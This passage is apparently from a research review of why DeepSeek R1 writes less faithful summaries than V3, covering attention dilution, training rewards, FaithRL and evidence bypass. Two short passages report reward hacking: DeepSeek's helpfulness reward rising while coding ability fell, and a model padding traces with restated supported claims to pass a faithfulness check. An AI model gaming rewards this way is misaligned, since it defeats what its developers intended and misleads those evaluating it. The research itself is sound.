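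The study's claims about prompted reasoning are inconsistent. According to the abstract, ordinary models use the context less when a prompt makes them reason step by step. In the results, the same prompt raised Llama 3.2 90B's score from 70.5 to 73.1. (The table labels two rows "CoT + CK Prompt", but the first must be the plain step-by-step prompt.) The text accompanying the table also reports the higher score, but adds that the answers covered much less of the context. They were often less than half as long, because the reasoning used up much of the token limit.

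Step-by-step prompting produced short answers that left out more and added slightly less. In a summary, that would lower completeness and might improve faithfulness. But turning on thinking raised completeness in Zhou and colleagues' study, so the prompting result is a poor guide to how reasoning models behave.

### Reasoning as a way of remembering

A model can add a fact from memory only if it recalls that fact, and reasoning helps models recall facts. Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on short factual questions without documents, with reasoning on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured how often at least one of the first $k$ was right. Reasoning raised this share for every model, in some cases nearly doubling it at large $k$. The models could therefore produce facts with reasoning that they almost never produced without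 it.

Part of the benefit didn't depend on the content of the trace. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model's accuracy on single answers rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Ordinary reasoning reached 27.9% and 56.9%, so most of its gain came from the extra computation. On the harder set, results improved with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

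This makes it harder to tell where an unsupported addition came from. If extra computation alone makes facts easier to recall, reasoning could contribute to "cannabis" appearing in R1's summary even if the trace never mentioned it.

The content of the trace mattered too. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and got the right one. Gekhman and colleagues extracted related facts like these from traces, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning off. This recovered most of the gain at larger values of $k$. The model could evidently use facts it had recalled much as it would use facts in a prompt, as assumed in the drift explanation.

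Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check each recalled fact, then compared traces containing only correct facts with traces containing at least one error. On the harder set of questions, 41.4% of the error-free traces led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with an error. On the easier set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so these gaps exaggerate the effect. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared traces for the same question. They plotted each question's success rate in traces with errors against its success rate in traces without them. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, and a slope of 1 would mean that errors made no difference. If the line for the harder set passed through zero, a question answered correctly in 50% of error-free traces would be answered correctly in about 42%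 of traces with errors. The remaining difference is much smaller than the overall figures suggest, and it doesn't prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer, since a model that goes wrong early may go wrong later for the same reason.

These experiments apply only partly to summaries. Reasoning helped with obscure facts, such as the year an engineer entered a hall of fame, but the facts R1 added to Vectara's summaries were easy. V3, which was built from the same base model as R1, should be able to recall that Rio is an animated film without a long reasoning trace. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) found that V3 was better than R1 at simple recall. On a test that required following a path through stored knowledge, V3 scored 0.865 and R1 0.725 when the path was short, and R1 did better only on longer paths.

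Better recall therefore probably doesn't explain additions such as "animated" or "South Korean". The trace could still contribute by giving the model an opportunity to mention them. It is also possible that both models recall these facts equally well and R1 has a stronger tendency to include them, which would fit the training explanation.

### Attention to the source as the trace grows

The argument that a long trace crowds out the source text has a simple mathematical basis. Before a model writes a token, each of its attention heads gives every earlier token a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

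$$w_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The weights determine how much information the head takes from each position. If all tokens have the same score, a source text of $n$ tokens followed by a trace of $t$ tokens gets a share of

$$\frac{n}{n+t}$$

A 500-token article's share of the context falls from 100% with no reasoning trace to 25% after 1,500 tokens of reasoning, not counting the prompt's instructions. *LaPA$^2$* (2025) calls this "attention dilution" and found that a curve of this shape closely matched measured attention to a fixed opening text. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) found that reasoning models' attention to the original input also fell as their traces grew. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) reports a similar decline in attention to images when models that reason about pictures write longer traces.

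Real scores aren't equal, and a model can compensate by scoring the source higher. If every source token's score is higher than the trace's by $b$, the source's share becomes

$$\frac{n e^{b}}{n e^{b}+t}$$

In the example, setting $b = 1.1$ raises the share from 25% back to 50%. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), which studies how a prompt's influence fades as a model writes, found that adding such a bias removed the fading or even reversed it. It also warns that attention weights alone are a misleading measure of influence. An attention head can give the source little weight and still pass on the one detail that matters, and the reasoning trace may also carry information from the source.

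Dilution can't account for much of the loss in Whitecross and Rahimi's experiment. On the shorter prompts, which were at least 4,000 tokens long, Qwen3-8B with thinking on wrote only 393 more tokens for the math version than for the direct one. Under the equal-score formula, those extra tokens would cut the prompt's share of attention by no more than about 9%, but accuracy fell by 27%. Either a small loss of attention greatly reduces accuracy or, more plausibly, the content of the reasoning interferes with the copying.

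*DySCO* (2026) studied attention heads that specialize in finding relevant text. When a model had to follow a chain of links through a prompt, its accuracy at each step fell from nearly perfect to about 20% as the prompt grew to 32,000 tokens. The specialized heads still ranked the right passage near the top, but the total attention it received shrank. This resembles the failures with the inserted key, where the model had what it needed to find the entry but still wrote the wrong value. The parallel is only suggestive, because *DySCO* lengthened the prompt, not the reasoning trace.

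*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) summarizes an earlier study, ReDeEP, which traced unfaithful answers in retrieval systems to two causes. Some attention heads that normally copy from the context failed to retain the information they had retrieved, and the feed-forward layers, which store much of a model's factual knowledge, added too much of that knowledge. If this account applies to summaries, "animated" would come from the feed-forward layers, and better copying wouldn't remove it.

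*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025), however, challenged the idea that some attention heads handle context and others handle memory. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), it found that heads could switch roles when the degree of conflict between context and memory changed only slightly. Nobody can yet tell from a model's heads whether a given word in a summary came from the article or from training.

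None of these studies measured R1 and V3 while they summarized the same documents. DeepSeek has released both models, so this comparison is feasible. It could show whether attention to the source drops before R1 writes an unsupported word.

### Documents that contradict what a model has learned

When a document is false, a model can't follow both the text and its memory, so its answer shows which one it relied on. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* tested R1 and V3 this way on 100 factual questions, each paired with a false passage written by GPT-4o mini. Both models gave the passage's answer 78% of the time. With 100 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points, so the test could have missed a modest difference but not a large one.

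R1's traces show how it came to follow false passages. One passage stated that the Arctic Circle crosses Norway at Oslo. R1 wrote in its trace that the Circle lies much farther north and that the passage might contain an error, but it answered "Oslo" because the question was about the passage. The trace therefore included both the stored knowledge and the reason to leave it out of the answer. This is close to what the checking explanation predicts, although V3 followed the passages just as often without any trace.

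The study also gave both models passages unrelated to the question. R1's reasoning traces averaged 1,311 tokens with these passages, compared with 199 when the passage was correct. R1 still declined to answer 94% of the time and V3 declined 93% of the time, which suggests that longer reasoning did not pull R1 toward answering from memory.

The reasoning models in *Lost-in-the-Later* weren't unusually resistant to false text. When the study swapped names and places in the context to make it false, o3's score fell by 3 points and Qwen3-235B's by 2, about the same as GPT-4o's, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell by 11.

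Models can be less likely to follow a document when they have already answered the question from memory. Jeripity Venkata showed newer models a single false sentence before a question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. When the models had first answered from memory in an earlier turn, the rates fell to 85% and 84%, and to 72% and 71% for well-known facts.

A reasoning trace that begins by recalling the answer might have the same effect, but the experiment didn't vary reasoning. Telling Claude and GPT-5.5 in the prompt what they had said earlier had much less effect than an actual earlier turn. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five models in the study did so essentially every time, so an explicit instruction also seems to be enough to prevent the problem on a task this simple.

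*Task Matters* found less reassuring results with longer passages. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower if the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted its stored knowledge than if the two agreed. Such contradictions barely affected its ability to extract a sentence from the passage. Summarizing usually involves rewording and some inference, so it is more like answering questions than extracting sentences.

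*Task Matters* also found that repeating a passage several times made models rely on it more when they were supposed to answer from it. A reasoning trace that quotes the article could have the same effect. If so, whether a trace helps or hurts faithfulness may depend less on its length than on how much of it restates the article and how much comes from the model's memory.

All of these tests have limited relevance to R1's summaries because they rely on contradictions, which are easy to notice and force the model to choose between the document and its memory. "Animated" doesn't contradict anything in the Rio passage, so R1 could follow the passage completely and still add the word. A model can therefore pass every test with false documents and still have a high hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard.

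Gaps in a document resemble that situation more than contradictions do. *LIR$^3$AG* (2025) classified a reasoning model's answers in a retrieval system. In 58.8% of them the model reasoned from the retrieved text, and in 39.0% it used its own knowledge, usually because the retrieved text was irrelevant. R1 had almost always declined to answer in that case, so this behavior may depend on the model and the prompt. But a model asked for a summary rarely has a reason to decline, even when the article has gaps that its stored knowledge can fill.

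## Whether training is responsible rather than the reasoning

R1 may add more to its summaries than V3 because it writes a trace first, or because DeepSeek trained it differently. Vectara ran an experiment that comes close to separating the two. It took the traces R1 had written for the articles, put them in V3's prompt, and told V3 to use the reasoning to write a concise summary. In a second test, it gave V3 no trace and added "Let's think step-by-step" to the prompt. HHEM scored the summaries, and the counts below assume that Vectara used all 1,006 articles:

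| Setup | Hallucination rate | Summaries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| V3 alone | 3.9% | 39 |
| V3 with R1's trace | 3.3% | 33 |
| V3 thinking step by step | 1.5% | 15 |
| R1 | 14.3% | 144 |

With R1's trace, V3's rate fell by 0.6 points. The 95% margin of error on that difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.039\times 0.961+0.033\times 0.967}{1006}}\approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 points, so the change could be due to chance. With step-by-step thinking, the rate fell by 2.4 points with a margin of 1.4, which is too much for chance.

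The gap between R1 and V3 is 10.4 points. Split into the effect of the trace on V3 and the difference that remains when both models have the same trace, it comes to

$$10.4 = -0.6 + 11.0$$

Even at the upper end of the margin, R1's trace would have raised V3's rate by only 1 point, about a tenth of the gap. Errors that HHEM misses don't explain this small effect, because a detector that flagged "animated" in R1's summary should also have flagged it in V3's. The test therefore rules out the simplest version of the drift explanation, in which the words of R1's trace would make any model depart from the article.

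R1's reasoning may still contribute to its unsupported details. V3 received the trace in a prompt, while R1 had learned to continue from its own reasoning, so R1 may be more likely than V3 to carry an unsupported detail from the trace into the summary. Vectara doesn't report how many traces contained these details. If "cannabis" was in the trace and V3 left it out, R1 is worse at filtering its own reasoning, but if it wasn't in the trace, R1 added the word while writing the summary. Someone rerunning the test could count how often each happens.

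Vectara's results also lack one of the four combinations of training and reasoning trace, R1 summarizing without a trace. If R1's hallucination rate stayed near 14% without a trace, its training would be enough to explain the gap. If the rate fell to about 4%, the gap would come from the training and the trace together.

The step-by-step result favors the checking explanation, since V3's own reasoning cut its rate by more than half. That reasoning also did better than R1's trace, by 1.8 points with a margin of 1.3. But Vectara doesn't give the length of these summaries or explain how it separated them from the reasoning, and a shorter or more literal summary would also score better. Yuan and Zhang found the opposite with GPT-4.1. Its AlignScore fell under every reasoning prompt they tried, though some of those scores are doubtful.

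### What DeepSeek rewarded

If training is responsible, the cause should be somewhere in R1's recipe. *DeepSeek-R1* describes five stages, of which the first produced the precursor R1-Zero:

| Stage | Material | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reinforcement learning (R1-Zero) | Problems in mathematics, programming and logic | A correct answer in the right format |
| 2. First fine-tuning | Thousands of R1-Zero's solutions, rewritten in a conversational style | Imitating the examples, all of which had correct answers |
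| 3. Reinforcement learning | Reasoning problems | A correct answer, with the trace in the right language |
| 4. Second fine-tuning | About 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others | Imitating the examples; reasoning examples had correct answers |
| 5. Reinforcement learning | Reasoning problems, with general requests added in the last 400 of 1,700 steps | A correct answer, or a high score from a model of helpfulness or safety |

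In the reinforcement learning stages, the model writes 16 responses to each question, and the training method compares their rewards. Response $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the "advantage"

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 responses are right and only correctness counts, each right response gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's score, including tokens in a false sentence.

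These stages gave the model little source text to depart from. The mathematics problems averaged 122 tokens and the logic problems about 420. Another 22,000 multiple-choice questions covered physics, chemistry, biology and related subjects. The model had to choose the most accurate option using both the question and its knowledge of the field, so training rewarded it for bringing in outside knowledge.

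However, much of this training could affect R1 only indirectly. DeepSeek started both rounds of fine-tuning from V3-Base, so the weights from the first three stages don't carry over into the final model. Those stages influence R1 through the 600,000 reasoning examples, which an earlier version of the model generated. Reinforcement learning on mathematics could therefore have directly changed how R1 writes summaries only in the last stage.

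General requests, such as editing, creative writing and factual questions, needed a different reward. DeepSeek had V3 compare pairs of responses and trained a reward model on 66,000 of its judgments. DeepSeek told V3 to write its own answer first, then correct any inaccuracies in the two responses and consider whether each was helpful, relevant and concise. Finally, V3 had to identify "missing important information" worth including.

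Those instructions don't include a criterion for keeping to a supplied text. "Animated" isn't inaccurate, and V3 could even count it as useful information that the other response lacked. The instructions do include following the user's instructions in their definition of helpfulness, so V3 could have penalized a summary for using outside knowledge. But it probably wouldn't have detected many such cases. When Ding and colleagues prompted V3 to find unfaithful sentences, it found only 21% of the clear ones.

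The recipe includes one instruction about faithfulness, but it concerns faithfulness to a reasoning trace rather than to a source. To turn R1-Zero's traces into readable solutions, DeepSeek used a prompt with instructions to "stay faithful and consistent with the given thought process" and add no new conclusions. Training on the results taught R1, at least in mathematics, to make its answer agree with its trace. If this habit extended to summaries, a detail that got into the trace would be more likely to appear in the summary. That could explain why R1's traces did V3 no harm, but this is speculation that nobody has tested.

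### The "overhelping" hypothesis

Vectara suggests that R1 "overhelps" by adding relevant details. This is consistent with its review of 50 pairs, in which nearly all of R1's extra errors were benign. Vectara doesn't say in the post which stage of training might be responsible.

Besides the helpfulness reward, another part of DeepSeek's training fits the hypothesis well. For some of the 200,000 general examples, the team had V3 write a thought process before the answer. Under the team's guidelines, the thought process should begin with who the user is and what they need, including "unstated needs". Someone who asks for a summary of a passage about *Rio* may not know that the film is animated, so a model trained to consider unstated needs may mention it.

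DeepSeek's test scores are also roughly what overhelping would predict:

| Test | V3 | R1 before the last stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 70.0 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 85.5 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval | 86.1 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

In the first two tests, an LLM judge compares responses to open-ended requests. IFEval measures whether a model follows instructions about format. The last stage of training raised R1's scores far above V3's on the judged tests but left its IFEval score slightly below V3's. A model that scores higher with judges but follows instructions slightly less reliably might well add facts to a summary. But the difference on IFEval is small, and instructions about format are very different from an instruction to use only the passage.

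DeepSeek says it built R1's helpfulness reward on the pipeline it had used for V3, with similar training prompts and preference pairs. Yet V3 added much less information that wasn't in the source. So the reward can't explain the difference by itself, unless it had a stronger effect on a model that already reasoned at length or had learned to look for unstated needs.

DeepSeek found that too much preference-based training was harmful. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming problems fell. This is a case of "reward hacking", in which a model learns to satisfy the reward without doing what its designers wanted, so the team kept this training short. DeepSeek doesn't report whether the same run also made the model add more to summaries.

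The paper reports no measure of faithfulness to a source at any stage of training, so it can't show when the additions began. Running the intermediate versions of R1 on Vectara's articles would test this directly.

### The May 2025 update of R1

In May 2025, DeepSeek released R1-0528, an update to R1 built on the same late-2024 V3 base. The company claimed that the update reduced hallucinations in rewriting and summarizing by 45% to 50%, though the English release note gives no figure. Vectara's leaderboard supports the claim, with R1's hallucination rate falling from 14.3% to 7.7%, a reduction of 46%. The drop of 6.6 points is well outside its margin of error of 2.7 points.

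The updated R1 also used more tokens to reason than the original. If long reasoning were the main cause of R1's unfaithful summaries, the update should have made them more common. Instead, the updated R1's rate of unfaithful summaries was slightly below the updated V3's 8.0%. The gap between R1 and V3 had disappeared, partly because V3 had become less faithful.

This is good evidence that R1's original rate wasn't an unavoidable result of reasoning, but weaker evidence about the cause. DeepSeek disclosed almost nothing about the new training, so we don't know whether it rewarded faithfulness directly, collected better examples, or improved the model more generally. Also, a model that reasons longer on hard problems might not write a longer trace about a three-sentence news item.

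### Early evidence from questions without documents

The idea that the training recipe matters more than the presence of a trace had already appeared that spring. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning relatives on factual questions. Four models trained with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, including R1, were all more accurate than their relatives. Most models trained with only one of the two were less accurate. The worst case, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning alone, fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

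TriviaQA normally comes with supporting text, but Yao and colleagues removed it to test what the models remembered. Their result doesn't carry over to grounded tasks. R1 had the full recipe and answered more trivia questions correctly than V3, yet it added far more to its summaries. Yao and colleagues also found that how much training had changed a model's weights didn't explain its errors. This finding may be more relevant to the training explanation, and it is a reason to doubt that these models had simply forgotten what they knew.

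### Faithful answers with unfaithful traces

Nie and colleagues examined how an outcome reward affects models that answer questions from documents. They studied small reasoning models, which take little compute to train repeatedly, on five sets of questions. They prompted the models to answer only from the supplied text. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether each answer was faithful and then checked every sentence of the reasoning trace against the text.

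On NewsQA, which asks about news articles, the traces were much worse than the answers:

| Model | Faithful answers | Traces with no unfaithful sentence | Traces whose key steps were all faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.4% | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.0% | 28.4% | 52.9% |

The first model is a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs. The 6% makes its traces look worse than they were, because one bad sentence is enough to fail a whole trace. When the model's answer was correct, 21% of the sentences in its trace were unfaithful. If errors were independent, a trace of only 12 sentences would be free of them about 6% of the time:

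$$(1-0.21)^{12}\approx 0.06$$

The judge also saw each sentence on its own, so if a model considered a wrong reading and then rejected it, the sentence stating that reading would still count as unfaithful.

The column on key steps partly corrects for this because it includes only sentences that mattered to the answer. To find these, Nie and colleagues removed sentences one at a time and measured how much less probable the answer became. They kept the sentence with the largest effect, looked for the earlier sentence that mattered most to that one, and continued until they reached the document. Most of the small R1 model's traces still contained an error in these key steps.

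To test whether such errors matter, Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write five follow-up questions about each misreading. In an invented example, the passage about the Øresund Bridge says that drivers pay a toll, and a user asks when the bridge opened. A model might correctly answer "July 2000" but write in its trace that train passengers pay a toll. A follow-up question would then ask who pays the toll. The small R1 model gave unfaithful answers to 59% of the follow-up questions, and Qwen3-1.7B to 49%.

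Those percentages overstate the danger. Nie and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to write misleading questions with added distractions, then asked each of the five questions five times and kept only the one with the most errors. A model that gets such questions wrong at random 30% of the time would get the selected questions wrong about 54% of the time in the trials used to select them. The experiment also had no comparison with equally tricky questions based on faithful traces, so it doesn't show how much of the failure came from the original misreading.

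### Training on correct answers alone

Nie and colleagues then trained three models on 8,000 questions with documents, using either an outcome reward or their method, FaithRL, which also rewards faithful sentences in the trace. The table gives averages over the five sets of questions. Accuracy here is the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer.

| Model | Measure | Before training | Outcome reward | FaithRL |
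|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Faithful answers | 66.2% | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| | Accuracy | 44.9 | 38.7 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Faithful answers | 81.3% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| | Accuracy | 60.2 | 63.7 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Faithful answers | 90.1% | 81.8% | 91.5% |
| | Accuracy | 69.3 | 69.9 | 73.7 |

The outcome reward made Qwen3-1.7B's answers 8 points less faithful while its accuracy barely changed. This drop is close to what the training explanation predicts, even though the training questions came with documents. The small R1 model's answers instead became 11 points more faithful, but its traces got worse. A chart without exact figures shows that on NewsQA, the share of its traces without unfaithful sentences fell during training as the share of faithful answers rose.

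The outcome-reward results may not reflect how well such training can work, though. The small R1 model became less accurate even though its training rewarded only accuracy, which suggests that something went wrong in that run. The chart also shows only one model's traces, so it isn't clear that outcome rewards usually damage traces.

### Rewarding each sentence

FaithRL uses Vectara's HHEM-2.1 to check the trace one sentence at a time. Leaving aside some penalties for repetition, the reward for a sentence $s$ in the trace is

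$$R(s)=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the final answer is wrong}\\ -1 & \text{if the answer is right but } s \text{ is unfaithful}\\ +1 & \text{if the answer is right and } s \text{ is faithful}\end{cases}$$

In the bridge example, FaithRL penalizes the sentence about train passengers, even though the answer was right, and still rewards the one about July 2000.

The second part of the method is resampling. When HHEM finds an unfaithful sentence, the software cuts the trace just before it and has the model continue from there. The original and the new response then share a faithful beginning and differ only in what follows. If their rewards are $R$ and $R'$, the shared part receives the average on balance, while the old and new continuations receive

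$$-\frac{R'-R}{2}\quad\text{and}\quad+\frac{R'-R}{2}$$

on top of that average. With rewards of −1 and +1, the beginning gets 0, the old continuation −1 and the new one +1. The training signal is concentrated at the point where the trace went wrong.

A model can exploit this reward by repeating claims the document supports. In one example, a model was asked whether *Wild City* or *Codine* had the director who was born earlier. Its trace kept restating who had directed which film and never compared the birth dates. Nearly all of its sentences could pass a faithfulness check, but none answered the question. Nie and colleagues therefore subtract points when a sentence closely resembles an earlier one.

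After training with FaithRL, the share of unfaithful sentences in traces with correct answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for the small R1 model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-32B, not HHEM, judged the sentences, so the models hadn't merely learned to satisfy the detector used in training. On the follow-up questions, the small R1 model's faithful answers rose from 41% to 66%, compared with 53% after training with the outcome reward. Some improvement was likely with any training, because the questions had been chosen based on the original model's failures.

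Most of the gain in faithful answers seems to depend on resampling. Without it, the small R1 model gave faithful answers 67.2% of the time, compared with 66.2% before training and 77.3% with an outcome reward. Accuracy still improved without resampling, from 44.9 to 54.3. Penalizing bad sentences may therefore not be enough unless the model is also given a better continuation.

FaithRL looks like the test in which a model keeps its reasoning but gets a reward for faithfulness. If so, the results favor the training explanation, because a different reward made both traces and answers more faithful. But it also made the models write much less. During training, Qwen3-1.7B produced an average of 231 tokens per sample with FaithRL and 1,805 with the outcome reward. FaithRL saves some tokens by reusing the start of a trace when it resamples, but it resampled only about 10% of the time for this model,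 so reuse can't explain most of the eightfold difference. Drift could therefore also explain the results, since the models may have become more faithful because they reasoned less. Training models with each reward to write traces of equal length would settle this.

Size mattered more than any of these methods for the models distilled from R1. Before any extra training, the 7-billion-parameter version gave faithful answers about 86% of the time, 20 points more than the 1.5-billion version, which scored lower than that even after FaithRL. Qwen3-1.7B gained only 1.3 points from FaithRL, about as much as from imitating a larger Qwen model. R1 has 671 billion parameters, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may respond differently. They didn't test summaries or compare any model with its own non-thinking mode.

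### Better answers that depend less on the document

An answer can be right and supported by the document even if the model would have given the same answer without reading it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*. In their main test, which uses questions about scientific papers, they edited the passage that determines each answer, for instance changing a gain of 4.2 points to 2.4 or "improves" to "degrades", and changed any other mentions to match. They use the term "evidence bypass" for cases where a model answers correctly from the original paper and gives the same answer after the edit.

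They applied the test to distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". In the on-policy version, the student writes its own responses and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The student here was Qwen3-4B-Base and the teacher a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The last column of the table is the share of questions on which the student correctly declined to answer after the evidence had been deleted. All figures are percentages:

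| Training | Accuracy, original paper | Accuracy, edited paper | Evidence bypass | Declined without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 22.0 |
| Correct answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 19.2 |
| Teacher's reasoning, if its answer was correct | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 16.0 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 14.4 |
| On-policy distillation with paired documents | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 | 19.1 |

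On-policy distillation improved accuracy on the original papers by 3.4 points but reduced it on the edited ones by 5.3 points. A test using only the original papers would have shown only the improvement. The share of the student's claims that the paper supported also fell, from 69.8% to 57.0%. Bypass rose by 20 points in the quarter of questions where the student most strongly favored the original answer before seeing the document, and by 5 points in the quarter where this preference was weakest.

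The third row is the most relevant to R1, because DeepSeek built most of R1's fine-tuning data similarly, collecting reasoning and keeping the examples with correct answers. In Xu and colleagues' test, training a model to imitate such reasoning raised bypass by 9.5 points, while training it on the answers alone raised bypass by 3.6. Reasoning examples may therefore weaken a model's dependence on documents even when every example is correct. However, R1's examples were mostly mathematics and programming problems that came without documents.

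Xu and colleagues give a simple argument for why ordinary training can't prevent this. Suppose each question $q$ appears with only one document $D$. A model that reads the document and a model that has learned to go straight from the question to the answer will produce the same outputs,

$$f(q,D)=g(q)$$

and earn the same reward on every training example. Nothing in the training favors the first model over the second. If each question appears with two documents that support different answers, a model that ignores the documents and always gives the same answer can be right at most half the time.

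Their remedy, in the last row of the table, is to train on such pairs with a penalty whenever the answer a document supports doesn't score higher than the other document's answer by a set margin. This recovered 66% of the accuracy lost on edited papers and kept 85% of the gain on the originals, but bypass was still higher than before any distillation. With a smaller student and a second set of questions, the method recovered 54% to 62% of the loss.

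The teacher in these experiments was an ordinary instruction-following model, and the students' responses were limited to 768 tokens. So the students came to rely less on the document without long reasoning, which supports the training explanation. But evidence bypass concerns answers that the document contradicts, and most of R1's extra errors don't contradict the document. The last column is closer to R1's case, since the student had to notice that the paper no longer contained the answer. After distillation, the student was less likely to decline and more likely to supply an answer anyway.

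Showing the teacher exactly which passage contained the answer had the largest effect. The student's accuracy rose to 60.6% on the original papers and 52.6% on the edited ones, and bypass fell to 14.8%, below its level before training, although the student never saw the marked passages. The same distillation method could therefore make a model rely less or more on its documents, depending on what information the teacher was given.
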